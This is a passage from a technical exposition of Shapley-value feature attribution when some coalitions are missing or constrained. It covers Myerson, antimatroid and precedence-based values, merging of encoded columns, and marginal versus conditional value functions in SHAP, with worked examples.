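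The ban removes only coalitions in which the apprentices earn nothing, yet it more than doubles their shares. The two surviving orders must have equal weight, because swapping the apprentices is an allowed relabelling that turns one order into the other. Shapley's restated axioms therefore allow only this division, and rejecting it means giving up at least one of them.

### Myerson's method

Another approach is to assign worths to the missing coalitions and then apply Shapley's formula. The simplest version sets every missing worth to zero, but Hellman and Peretz call this choice arbitrary because it makes the shares depend on where worth is measured from. In the bank example, suppose {income, debt} is set to 0 and each feature adds a further 10 to every admissible coalition it belongs to. Every share should rise by 10. But the worth of {income, debt} stays at 0, so Shapley's formula adds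 16⅔ to the share of years at the address and only 6⅔ to each of the others. Assigning a very large cost to impossible coalitions is worse, because in a cost-sharing game some players would then pay huge sums, others would receive them, and the real costs would hardly affect the shares.

Myerson's method, which adds the worths of the connected pieces, avoids this. If every feature adds 10, {income, debt} gains 20. In the original bank example, the missing worth becomes 0, and Shapley's formula then gives 31⅔ to income, 66⅔ to years at the address and 21⅔ to debt. In the unanimity game on {1,2}, the method gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), because {1,3} was already worth 0 in that game.

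Myerson's rule is unique too, but under different axioms. Shapley's axioms keep the list of coalitions fixed and compare different games. Myerson keeps v fixed and compares different graphs. His axioms are:

- Component efficiency: the members of each connected part of the graph divide the worth of that part among themselves.
- Fairness: when a link is removed, the two players it connected gain or lose the same amount.

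Myerson's *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* proves that fair rules of this kind are unique and closely related to the Shapley value. The unanimity game on {1,2} with the line 1–2–3 shows how the axioms work. Without the link between players 1 and 2, player 1 is alone and receives 0. Players 2 and 3 are worth 0 together, and fairness gives them equal shares, so each receives 0. Restoring the link must benefit players 1 and 2 equally, so they have equal shares on the full line.

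Removing the link between players 2 and 3 instead leaves player 3 with 0, and players 1 and 2 divide 1 equally. Restoring this link must change the shares of players 2 and 3 by the same amount, d. Player 2 then has 1/2 + d, player 1 has the same, and player 3 has d. These add up to 1 + 3d, but the grand coalition is worth 1, so d = 0.

Myerson's rule does not satisfy the restated null player axiom. In the game worth 1 only for all three players, it gives each player 1/3, including the middle player, whom that axiom treats as null. Myerson's rule also restores the hub's importance in the five-player majority game. *Cooperative Games under Augmenting Systems* (Bilbao, 2003) derives a formula for the shares in a star, which gives the hub 3/5 and each outer player 1/10. In Myerson's completed game, the outer players are worth nothing without the hub, so the hub raises the worth from 0 to 1 whenever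 it joins third, fourth or fifth.

Myerson's axioms are harder to motivate for features than for traders. Requiring two traders to benefit equally from a link makes sense because either could refuse it. Features can't refuse, and the data determine which sets of them can be recorded. An analyst could instead justify the rule by defending the worth it assigns to the missing sets. For {income, debt}, that means assuming that the two features' joint effect would equal the sum of their separate effects.

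### Antimatroids, augmenting systems and arbitrary lists

Adding up connected pieces works only if the pieces do not overlap. Suppose a game has more than three players, and {1,2} and {2,3} are admissible but {1,2,3} is not. The largest admissible sets inside {1,2,3} are the two pairs, and adding their worths counts player 2 twice. Game theorists have therefore looked for kinds of lists of admissible sets on which a similar method still works.

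One kind is the antimatroid, which suits hierarchies where some players need permission from others. An antimatroid contains the empty set and the union of any two of its coalitions, and every nonempty coalition in it has at least one member who can leave so that the remaining coalition is still admissible. Algaba, Bilbao and colleagues, in *Cooperative games on antimatroids*, give any missing coalition the worth of the largest admissible coalition inside it. There is always exactly one such largest coalition, because the union of all the admissible coalitions inside a set is itself admissible.

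The admissible coalitions of the expert and the two apprentices form an antimatroid. The largest admissible subset of {2,3} is the empty set, so the two apprentices are worth 0 together, as they were before the ban. The completed game is the same as the original, so the expert again receives 8/3. *Axiomatizations of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games on Antimatroids* gives axioms that determine this rule, with conditions on both the game and the antimatroid.

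The line 1–2–3 is not an antimatroid, because {1} and {3} are admissible but their union is not. Augmenting systems cover both cases. They require that if two admissible coalitions share a member, their union is also admissible. They also require that if one admissible coalition lies inside a larger one, some player from the larger one can be added to the smaller to form another admissible coalition. Bilbao proves that the pieces of a missing coalition are always disjoint if and only if the first condition holds.

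Algaba, Bilbao and Slikker (2010), in *A Value for Games Restricted by Augmenting Systems*, give an example that neither graphs nor antimatroids can describe. Every two of the four players are linked except players 1 and 4, who are the only ones with a licence to sell. A coalition is admissible if it is connected and has at least one licence. Player 2 alone is inadmissible, which rules out a graph, since graphs admit every single player. The coalition {1,4} is also inadmissible, even though {1} and {4} are both admissible, which rules out an antimatroid because the union of two admissible coalitions would have to be admissible.

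On any augmenting system, exactly one rule satisfies component efficiency, balanced contributions, and the condition that players who belong to no admissible coalition receive nothing. Balanced contributions requires that, for any two players, each one's withdrawal changes the other's payoff by the same amount. *Axiomatizations of the Shapley value for games on augmenting systems* also addresses this class of games.

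An inseparable pair is not an augmenting system, because neither player can join the empty coalition alone. In *The Shapley value for arbitrary families of coalitions*, Aguilera, Di Marco and Escalante (2010) consider arbitrary lists of coalitions. They compare an approach based on efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom with one based on linearity and the shares in unanimity games, and identify the lists on which the two coincide.

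Calvo and Gutiérrez-López obtain a rule for every list by using Harsanyi dividends, the coefficients from Shapley's proof. They calculate dividends only for admissible coalitions and divide each one equally among its members. An inseparable pair worth 10 has a dividend of 10, so each member receives 5. This violates the restated null player axiom, which required both to receive 0. The rule instead satisfies a version of Myerson's fairness, under which removing a coalition from the list changes what each of its members receives by the same amount. This property and component efficiency together determine a unique rule on any list. On graphs, the rule agrees with Myerson's.

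Another way to give inseparable players a share is to credit players as they are removed. Faigle and Peis (2006), in *Cooperative Games with Lattice Structure*, remove one player from the largest admissible coalition, move to the largest admissible coalition without that player, and repeat until no players are left. They then average each player's share over all such sequences. Removing either member of an inseparable pair leaves only the empty set, so the removed member receives the full 10, and each member again averages 5.

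In the example of the expert and the apprentices, this method gives a result between the two earlier ones. There are five possible sequences, because removing the expert at any point ends the process. The expert receives 4 if removed first, 3 in each of the two sequences where one apprentice is removed first, and 1 in each of the two where both apprentices are removed first. The expert's average is 12/5, and each apprentice's is 4/5.

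Both methods need a justification for how they treat missing coalitions. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López justify theirs with two conditions. Removing a coalition whose dividend is zero should not change anyone's share, and the shares must depend only on the worths of admissible coalitions. They prove that any extension of the Shapley value to incomplete lists that meets both conditions must treat a missing coalition as if its dividend were zero.

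Setting a missing coalition's dividend to zero is reasonable for players who cannot cooperate, since they produce no joint gain, but for features it is a guess about the model. In the bank example, the dividend of {income, debt} was 80 before its worth was removed. Replacing that dividend with zero raises the share of years at the address from 40 to 66⅔, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

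## Restricting the joining order and merging features

An analyst can avoid guessing the missing worths by averaging over only the joining orders that do not use them. The restated axioms usually allow many such averages, so the analyst needs a further reason to choose one. When features are inseparable, every joining order uses a missing worth, but merging those features into one player removes the need for it.

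### Players who must wait for others

In 1992 Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern studied games in which some players can join only after certain others. As Algaba and van den Brink explain in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (2019), a coalition is admissible in these games if it includes everyone its members must wait for, and only admissible coalitions have a worth. Faigle and Kern's value averages each player's marginal contributions over all joining orders that follow the waiting rules, weighting each order equally.

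Bob, the loan applicant with two undefined coalitions, fits this model. His credit must enter before his failed check, which leaves three orders, and the restated symmetry axiom does not determine their weights. Faigle and Kern replaced that axiom with a stronger one, hierarchical strength. For an admissible coalition T, let hᵢ(T) be the fraction of admissible orders in which i is the last member of T to enter. The axiom requires the members of T to divide the unanimity game u_T in proportion to these fractions.

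Together with efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, hierarchical strength determines a unique value, as Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz report in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*. (Linearity is additivity plus the condition that rescaling all worths rescales all shares.) The proof follows Shapley's. Players outside T are null in u_T, so by efficiency each member i receives exactly hᵢ(T). Any v on the admissible coalitions splits uniquely into unanimity games, which gives

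φᵢ(v) = Σ_{T ∋ i} c_T · hᵢ(T),

where T runs over the admissible coalitions and only their worths enter the dividends c_T. If nobody has to wait, every member of T is last equally often, and the formula becomes Shapley's.

The hierarchical strength axiom gives little independent support for weighting the admissible orders equally, because it measures a player's strength by counting each of those orders once. Anyone who doubts equal weights has the same reason to doubt the axiom.

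Oddly, a feature that adds nothing to a game can also change how the value divides the worth among the others. In Bob's case, gender joins after credit in two of the three allowed orders, so in the unanimity game on these two features, gender receives 2/3 and credit receives 1/3. Without the failed check in the list of features, they would receive 1/2 each. The check moves a sixth of the worth from credit to gender, even though it adds nothing to this game and no other feature has to join after it. Algaba and van den Brink call such players irrelevant and describe a modified rule that ignores them. The rule divides each dividend c_T using only the orders of T's own members, which restores the equal split.

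### Causes before effects

In Bob's case the waiting rule comes from a gap in the model. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, apply the same kind of rule when every coalition has a worth. Their reason is causal. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and Shapley's symmetry axiom gives them equal scores, but an analyst may want all the credit to go to the cause. An asymmetric Shapley value is any average of the form

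φᵢ(v) = Σ_π w(π) · [ v(P(π, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π, i)) ],

where the weights w(π) are not negative and add up to 1. The "distal" version gives equal weight to all orders in which known causes precede their effects, and no weight to the rest. This is Faigle and Kern's average, with the causal graph as the waiting rule. The "proximate" version puts effects first.

Frye and colleagues write that these values are the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. Monotonicity is also needed to rule out negative weights, and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it when citing the theorem. Even with all four axioms, the analyst must still choose w.

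Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They let age, sex, native country and race enter before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small score under Shapley's formula but the largest score under this causal order, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so when it enters first it gets credit for information those features would otherwise provide.

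Frye and colleagues use the opposite order to test for discrimination. They simulated two colleges that both admit more men than women. At the first, the only reason is that more women apply to the more competitive department. At the second, men also benefit from referrals that do not appear in the data. They placed department before gender, so that gender would get credit only for what the choice of department did not already explain. Gender's score was zero at the first college and positive at the second. If gender had entered first, it would have received credit at both colleges, because it predicts admission at both.

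If sex joins first, its score measures how much the model's prediction varies with sex by any route, whereas if it joins after department, its score measures the variation that remains once the department is known. A reader therefore has to know which order produced the score.

The joining order can also follow time. Frye and colleagues allowed only the chronological order when they explained a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, divided into 178 steps. The scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while Shapley's scores stayed within a factor of ten across the whole recording. Each recording is an arbitrary slice of continuous activity, so the early steps score highly because they enter first, and the later steps add little once the model has them. The running total of the scores through step t approximates the accuracy possible with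 the first t steps. It closely matched the accuracy of separate models that Frye and colleagues trained on those steps alone.

### An ordered copy

This example shows how a causal order affects a redundant feature. Let A and B be independent fair coins that take the values +1 or −1, and let C always copy B. The model outputs A × B, and in the case to explain all three features equal 1. The worth of a set is the average output over cases that share its observed values (the conditional value function). A set is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise. Since B causes C, B must join before C, which leaves three of the six possible orders.

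| Joining order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues discuss a copied feature of this kind and say that the causal order both gives the copy a score of zero and leaves the other features' scores as they were without it. Without C, A and B would receive 1/2 each. The first half of the claim is right, but the second half fails under the equal weights that Frye and colleagues define. Because C has to follow B, B tends to enter early, and A precedes B in only one order out of three. For any model with a copied feature, A's score under these weights is

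φ_A = (1/3) · [ v({A}) − v(∅) ] + (2/3) · [ v({A, B}) − v({B}) ],

whereas without C both weights are 1/2. Shapley's formula over all six orders also gives A these weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so the causal order only moves C's share to B.

More copies make the distortion worse. With k copies that all have to follow B, A enters before B in 1/(k + 2) of the orders. Eight copies reduce B's score to 1/10 and raise A's to 9/10, although the copies' own scores are zero and the model still depends on A and B in the same way.

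The claim would hold for any weights that put A before B half the time, for instance if C always had to enter last. It also holds for the modified rule that ignores irrelevant players, because C is irrelevant once it has to follow B. A third rule, the conjunctive permission value, which Algaba and van den Brink also describe, gives the same result. Like the antimatroid rule, it assigns each inadmissible coalition the worth of its largest admissible subset. This lowers v({A, C}) from 1 to 0, and the scores for A, B and C become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

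### Softer priorities

A causal graph often leaves many orders open. Lee and colleagues let the analyst favour some of these orders by giving each feature i a positive weight λᵢ. A feature with a larger weight tends to enter later, which they suggest for contributors that the analyst trusts less. The probability of an allowed order π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is proportional to

Π_t [ λ_{π_t} · |M_t| / Σ_{k ∈ M_t} λ_k ],

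where M_t contains those of the first t features that could have entered last among them. Without the factor |M_t|, equal weights would not give equal probabilities. In the coin example, either A or C can be last. If we chose between them at random and then filled the remaining places backwards in the same way, the order B, C, A would have probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. A would then receive 3/4 instead of 2/3.

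The first of two stages in the axiomatic argument for this rule limits the possible rules to weighted averages over the allowed orders. It uses efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom, monotonicity and an axiom called maximal support. Under maximal support, a feature receives nothing in the unanimity game on an admissible coalition T if another member of T has to join after it, because it can never complete T.

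The second stage selects one average from this family. It assumes that an order's probability is a product of one factor per step, and that each candidate's chance at a step is proportional to its weight. The last axiom requires all allowed orders to be equally likely when the weights are equal. Like hierarchical strength, this axiom states the equal-weight choice more than it justifies it.

Giving a feature a larger weight because we distrust it can raise its score. If we double A's weight in the coin example, A's score rises from 2/3 to 5/6 and B's falls from 1/3 to 1/6, because A gets its credit from joining after B. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a larger weight does not directly lower a feature's score, but means that the feature is evaluated when more of the others are already present.

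Priorities can also conflict. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no joining order respects all three preferences. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) penalises violations instead of forbidding them. When the individual weights are equal, the probability of an order π is proportional to exp(−β · V(π)), where V(π) is the total strength of the priorities that π violates. Setting β = 0 gives Shapley's formula, and a large β concentrates the probability on the orders with the smallest V(π).

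They used this rule to divide credit among 20 language models whose answers another model combines into one. They based the priorities on human preferences between pairs of models and used the individual weights to favor open-source models. With no priorities, GPT-4 scored highest, at 1.26. At β = 32 it scored 6.85, more than five times the next model's score. When they also set the open-source preference to 32, GPT-4 fell to fourth place with 1.05. Lee, Tang and colleagues conclude that this kind of valuation is "not a one-button operation" and recommend reporting how the scores change with the settings.

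Penalties do not help when worths are missing, because every joining order keeps some weight for any finite β. The formula therefore still depends on the worths of Bob's two undefined coalitions.

### The cost of exact scores

Forbidding some joining orders can make the scores easier to compute. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, consider data in which one feature influences all the others and nothing else connects them. Exact Shapley values with conditional averages are intractable for such data, even for a model that uses a single feature. Requiring the influential feature to enter first makes exact scores feasible for decision trees, because the remaining features are independent once its value is known.

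In other cases, grouping the orders reduces the computation. Orders with the same set of features before i form one class, as in the subset form of Shapley's formula. The benchmark network *Child* has about 741 billion allowed orders but only about 2,003 classes per feature on average. The exact method needs a tree-shaped causal graph and may still be slow if the tree is deep and has many branches. For other graphs, Companeetz and colleagues sample orders at random. On *Child*, 1,000 samples gave an average relative error of about 8%. They also caution that the arrows in a network fitted to data need not be causal, so taking the joining order from such a network adds an assumption.

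### Merging columns into one player

The second repair is for inseparable features, which no choice of orders can score one by one. If the features in a group G always enter together, the game has m = n − |G| + 1 players, and the group's score is

φ_G(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S ∪ G) − v(S) ],

where S runs over the sets of features outside G. Amoukou and colleagues prove that when G contains the columns that encode one categorical feature, φ_G equals the score that feature would have had without any encoding.

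Analysts often score the columns separately and add up the results, which gives a different answer. Suppose a model outputs 24 for applicants who are both employed and married, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants are employed. Marital status is independent of employment, with a third of applicants married, a third single and a third divorced. The average output is 4, so the Shapley values for an employed, married applicant must add up to 20. Knowing only that the applicant is employed raises the average to 8, and knowing only that the applicant is married raises it to 12. With marital status as one player, employment receives (4 + 12)/2 = 8 and marital status receives (8 + 16)/2 = 12.

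The three columns can also be separate players, again with conditional averages. Learning that the applicant is not single then leaves two options, and learning that the applicant is also not divorced leaves only one.

| Method | Employment | "Married" | "Single" | "Divorced" | Marital status in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged columns | 8 | – | – | – | 12 |
| Separate columns | 9 | 6⅓ | 2⅓ | 2⅓ | 11 |
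| Owen value | 8 | 7 | 2½ | 2½ | 12 |

Employment gains a point because three features now carry information about marital status, and any of them can join before it. On average, the features already included when employment joins make it more certain that the applicant is married, and employment then contributes more. Encoding the same answer in more columns would change the scores again, even if the model's predictions stayed the same.

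Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on four categorical census features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Replacing the sum of the column scores with the merged score changed the ranking of the features for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, education went from important to unimportant. In a simulated linear model, the summed score often had the wrong sign.

The last row of the table uses a rule that Guillermo Owen published in 1977 for players who belong to groups. It averages each player's contribution over the orders in which the members of every group enter consecutively. In any such order, the members' contributions add up to the contribution of the whole group, so the group's total equals its merged score. The rule also divides that total among the members.

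To divide a group's score among its columns, the Owen value needs worths for parts of the group, such as the "married" column without the other two. Here, conditional averages supply those worths. If the columns are inseparable, the worths are missing and the Owen value is undefined, so the analyst can report only the merged score unless they invent a convention for the missing sets.

### Combining order and groups

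An analyst can impose both restrictions. In the coin example, suppose that C must come immediately after B. Only the orders A, B, C and B, C, A remain, and weighting them equally gives A and B 1/2 each and C nothing. This is the result Kumar and colleagues expected from the causal order alone.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use both on data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their model predicts survival without relapse, and they score its features by their contribution to the C-index, roughly the fraction of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and their model reaches 0.754. They merge the activity levels of 500 genes into one player and add two summaries of the gene data as further players. All three have to enter before tumour stage, on the assumption that genes affect survival partly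 through the stage of the disease.

Shapley's formula gives the genes 0.130 and tumour stage 0.091, although leaving out the gene data lowers the C-index only to 0.731, which suggests that genes hardly matter. When the genes must join first, they receive 0.173 and tumour stage 0.062. The model has not changed, so the shift shows how much of the information it gets from tumour stage is also available from the genes. van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the scores causally without further assumptions. The genes' 0.173 is a sum over three players, and the result for encoded columns shows that merging them into one player could have produced a different score.

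In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study "skills", documents of rules, examples and scripts that tell an AI agent how to do a task. Some sets of a skill's parts form a broken document, for example when a rule refers to a deleted script. The score for such a set would reflect how well the agent copes with the damage. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate a part only together with everything it depends on. They also keep each section's parts next to one another in the joining order, following Eyal Winter's extension of the Owen value to groups within groups.

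On four benchmarks, Li and colleagues' scores added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured benefit of the document's content. This checks their sampling, since exact scores add up correctly whatever weights the orders have. Their editing test is better evidence of whether the scores are useful. An editor that used the scores to shorten the documents kept 69% of the text on average, and performance fell by 1.3 percentage points, with no significant change on any benchmark. Their sampler draws some allowed orders more often than others. They state its distribution as part of the definition of a score and do not claim that this weighting is the right one.

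### Who chooses the order and the groups

There is little choice about grouping encoded columns, because they all come from one answer, but other groupings depend on judgement. Kumar and colleagues point out that an analyst has to decide whether two related features count as separate players, and that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results because of this decision alone.

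Lee and colleagues tested how the joining order affects the scores by repeating the census experiment, first with the coarse order that puts four demographic features first, and then with a more detailed graph that included relations suggested by an AI system, such as education before occupation. The scores changed noticeably between the two. They then altered the detailed graph one arrow at a time. Most changes moved the list of scores by less than 5% of its overall size, but a few arrows had a much larger effect. They recommend this test for finding the arrows that most need checking, though it measures only how much an error would matter and can't show whether an arrow is correct.

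Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Frye and colleagues see it as a drawback that comes with flexibility, and ask that an expert verify any causal claim before it enters the calculation. Data are not always enough to verify such a claim. In the coin example, reversing the arrow between B and C gives the 1/3 to C and nothing to B, but the two coins always match, so no number of observed cases could show which is the copy.

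## Marginal and conditional value functions

An analyst who cannot tell which coin is the copy has no basis for a causal order. The analyst can instead keep every joining order and every coalition, and decide what each coalition is worth. Analysts mostly use one of two value functions. The marginal function fills in absent features with values from any case in the data, even if the resulting input is impossible. The conditional function averages only over cases that share the coalition's observed values.

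### The two formulas

Let x be the case to explain and X a case drawn at random from the data. For a coalition S, let R be the set of all other features, so that x_S holds the observed values in S and X_R holds the random case's values for the rest. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where E is the average over random cases. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

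where the average covers only the cases that agree with x on S.

A table of past cases can illustrate both functions. For the marginal function, we take every row, overwrite the columns in S with the values from x, run the model on the edited rows and average the outputs. For the conditional function, we keep only the rows that match x on every column in S, run the model on them unedited and average the outputs. Both functions assign the average prediction to the empty coalition and f(x) to the full set, so they can differ only on the coalitions in between.

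If the features are independent, deleting rows does not change the mix of values in the other columns, and the two functions agree. Sarpong and Commey point out that the functions agree only in that case. Other authors call the marginal function "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold".

Some versions of the marginal function also draw each absent feature from a different row, which removes the dependence among absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this changes even the baseline. If two features are always equal, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them, its average output is 1/2 on real rows but 1/4 when each feature is drawn separately. The calculations below draw all absent features from the same row.

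### What SHAP defines and what it computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional value function. To make this function computable, they assumed that features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Kernel SHAP, their algorithm for models of any type, relies on this assumption, so it estimates the marginal function even when the features are strongly dependent. Kumar and colleagues find the same mismatch between definition and algorithm in an older method, Shapley sampling values.

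The current software still works this way. According to SHAP's documentation, the kernel explainer replaces an absent feature with the values it takes in a "background" data set that the user supplies. For models built from decision trees, SHAP by default computes the marginal function if the user supplies background data and a "path-dependent" substitute otherwise. SHAP introduced this default in version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also describes the marginal function as the default in recent releases. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent method for trees by default.

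The path-dependent method sends the case down the tree. At a split on a feature in the coalition, it follows the case's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. The result can differ from the conditional function, although the two are often treated as the same. Kumar and colleagues explain that a tree holds no information about features it never splits on, so the method gives those features no credit, whereas the conditional function may give them some.

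SHAP users can also choose the conditional function for a linear model by changing the rule for hiding features. The documentation of SHAP's linear explainer describes the marginal option as "true to the model" and the conditional option as "true to the data".

### Two models that agree on every possible input

A small example shows how far apart the two functions can be. Features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The possible inputs are therefore (0,0) and (1,1). Compare two models:

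f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂).

Since x₁ − x₂ is zero on every possible input, f and g make the same prediction on all of them. They differ only at the impossible inputs (1,0), where f gives 1 and g gives 11, and (0,1), where f gives 0 and g gives −10.

The case to explain is (1,1), where both models predict 1. The average prediction is 0.5, so the scores must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. We find the marginal worth of {1} under g by holding x₁ at 1 and drawing x₂ from the data. Half the draws give (1,0) and half give (1,1), so the worth is (11 + 1)/2 = 6. For {2}, we hold x₂ at 1 and draw x₁, which gives (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5. The conditional function never uses predictions at (1,0) or (0,1), because every case with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1, and vice versa.

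| Coalition | Marginal, f | Marginal, g | Conditional, f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| {2} | 0.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two joining orders, so each score is the average of two marginal contributions:

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})],
φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})].

The marginal function gives f the scores ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5 and ½(0) + ½(0) = 0. It gives g the scores ½(5.5) + ½(5.5) = 5.5 and ½(−5) + ½(−5) = −5. The conditional function gives both models ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 for each feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through f in the same way and uses it to argue for the marginal function.

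If we replace the 10 in g with any number c, the predictions on possible inputs stay the same, but the marginal scores become (0.5 + c/2, −c/2). When c = −1, the model is x₂ and the second feature gets all the credit. The marginal scores therefore depend on which of these models the training procedure happened to produce, even though all of them fit the data equally well. The conditional scores are the same for every c, and for any two models that agree on all possible inputs, because the conditional value function uses only the predictions on those inputs.

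This can count in favour of either value function. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers in one room. Someone who cares only about predictions in normal operation has no use for a score of −5 that describes a model's response to readings that never occur. But if the second thermometer breaks and sticks at 0 while the first reads 1, g's prediction jumps from 1 to 11 and f's stays at 1. A reader could get some indication of this risk from the marginal scores, but none from the conditional scores.

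### Impossible inputs and the marginal function

The marginal function assigns a worth to every coalition, provided that the model returns a number for every combination of feature values. However, it relies on hybrid inputs, which may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues give an example with an engineered feature, which the analyst computes from other features. The data have two normally distributed features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0, and a third, x₃ = x₁x₂.

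To find the marginal worth of {1,2} for the case (1, 2, 2), we keep x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and take x₃ from other rows. The row (−1, 0.5, −0.5), for example, gives the hybrid input (1, 2, −0.5), which is impossible because x₃ must equal x₁x₂. Because the features are continuous, practically every draw produces an impossible input, so the worth of {1,2} depends almost entirely on the model's outputs for such inputs. The model was trained on nothing like them, and Kumar and colleagues object that its outputs there need not have any bearing on a case that can occur.

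The choice of formula then matters as it did for f and g. A model that outputs x₃ and one that outputs x₁x₂ agree on every possible input. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the average output is 0 and the prediction for (1, 2, 2) is 2. The marginal scores are (0, 0, 2) for the first model and (1, 1, 0) for the second.

Because marginal scores depend on the model's behaviour away from the data, someone who controls that behaviour can make them misleading.

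The conditional function avoids impossible inputs without removing any coalition. If the case being explained is possible, every average includes at least that case, because it matches itself on the features in any S. Bob, the loan applicant, had two coalitions with undefined worths because Causal SHAP paired his failed credit check with good credit. Conditional averages would pair it only with bad credit, since only applicants with bad credit fail the check, so all eight worths would be defined and Shapley's theorem would apply.

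### Credit for features that the model never uses

The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. In the two-feature example, f does not use x₂, but x₂ gets half of the credit. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1 because it reveals the value of x₁.

This does not break the null player axiom, which applies to the game v, not the model f. As Janzing and colleagues point out, f does not depend on x₂, but x₂ is not a null player in v, since v({2}) − v(∅) = 0.5.

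If f ignores a feature, that feature is always null in the game under the marginal function, because overwriting its column changes no output and every marginal contribution is therefore zero. Symmetry does not carry over from the model to the game in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, their scores at (2,2) are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the features identically. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reasonably disagree, arguing that the rarer value accounts for more of the distance from the average. The conditional function gives the same scores here because the features are independent.

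Sundararajan and Najmi also find that unused features receive credit in practice. Their linear model of diabetes progression uses three of ten features, but the conditional function assigns nonzero scores to the other seven. They note that if a model excludes a feature to comply with a fairness rule, an auditor who sees a large conditional score for that feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

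Their charge that the conditional function also violates linearity is weaker. In their example, the cases (x, y) = (1,1) and (1,2) are common and (5,5) is very rare. One model outputs y² and another outputs x. For the case (5,5), they treat y as the only player in the first model, where it scores 22.5, and leave it out of the second. In the sum of the two models, y scores 13.25 instead of 22.5. But the players differ between these games. If x and y are players in all three, y scores 11.25 for the first model, 2 for the second and 13.25 for the sum, as linearity requires. The real difficulty is that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists, which matters for a forest of decision trees, where each tree may use different features.

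No value function can always give zero credit to idle features and equal scores to models that give the same output on every possible input. In the two-feature example, the models x₁ and x₂ give the same output on every possible input, so each feature would need the same score in both models. Feature x₂ would have to score 0 because the first model does not use it, and x₁ would have to score 0 because the second model does not use it. But efficiency requires the two scores to add up to 0.5. When features are this closely tied, an analyst who keeps efficiency has to give up one of the other two conditions.

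### Counting the same coalition more than once

Conditional scores also change when the data contain a copy of a feature. In the earlier coin example, the model outputs A × B and all values equal 1. The independent coins A and B score 1/2 each when C, the copy of B, is left out.

Now add C and leave all six joining orders in play. Feature A earns nothing when it joins first and earns 1 when it joins second or third, so its score rises to 2/3. B and C score 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula for a copied feature,

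φ_B = φ_C = (1/3) · [ v({B}) − v(∅) ] + (1/6) · [ v({A, B}) − v({A}) ],

which here gives 0/3 + 1/6. The two columns together hold 1/3, less than the 1/2 that B had alone. The model, its predictions and the information in the data have not changed.

This happens because different coalitions now represent the same knowledge. Because C is a copy of B, {B}, {C} and {B,C} all fix the same two features, and {A,B}, {A,C} and {A,B,C} all fix all three. The game has eight coalitions but only four states of knowledge: nothing, A, the shared value of B and C, or everything. Shapley's formula counts the third state three times. It weights A's marginal contribution by 1/6 for joining {B}, 1/6 for joining {C} and 1/3 for joining {B,C}. These are the same step from the same state of knowledge, and their combined weight of 2/3 is A's score. Without the copy, this step had a weight of 1/2.

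The marginal value function avoids this problem if the model uses only A and B, because C is then a null player and A and B still get 1/2 each. If the model instead uses A and the average of B and C, A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each.

Merging B and C into one player would restore the even split under the conditional function too, but merging works only when the redundancy lies between individual features. With x₃ = x₁x₂, no feature copies another, so there is no natural pair to merge. But any two of the three features determine the third, as long as none is zero. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 2, x₂ must be 2. The three pairs and the full set therefore carry the same information and have the same value, so the feature that joins third always adds nothing. In the case (1, 2, 2), knowing only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the expected output at 0, while knowing only x₃ raises it to 2. The conditional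 scores are 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, whichever of the two models produced the prediction.

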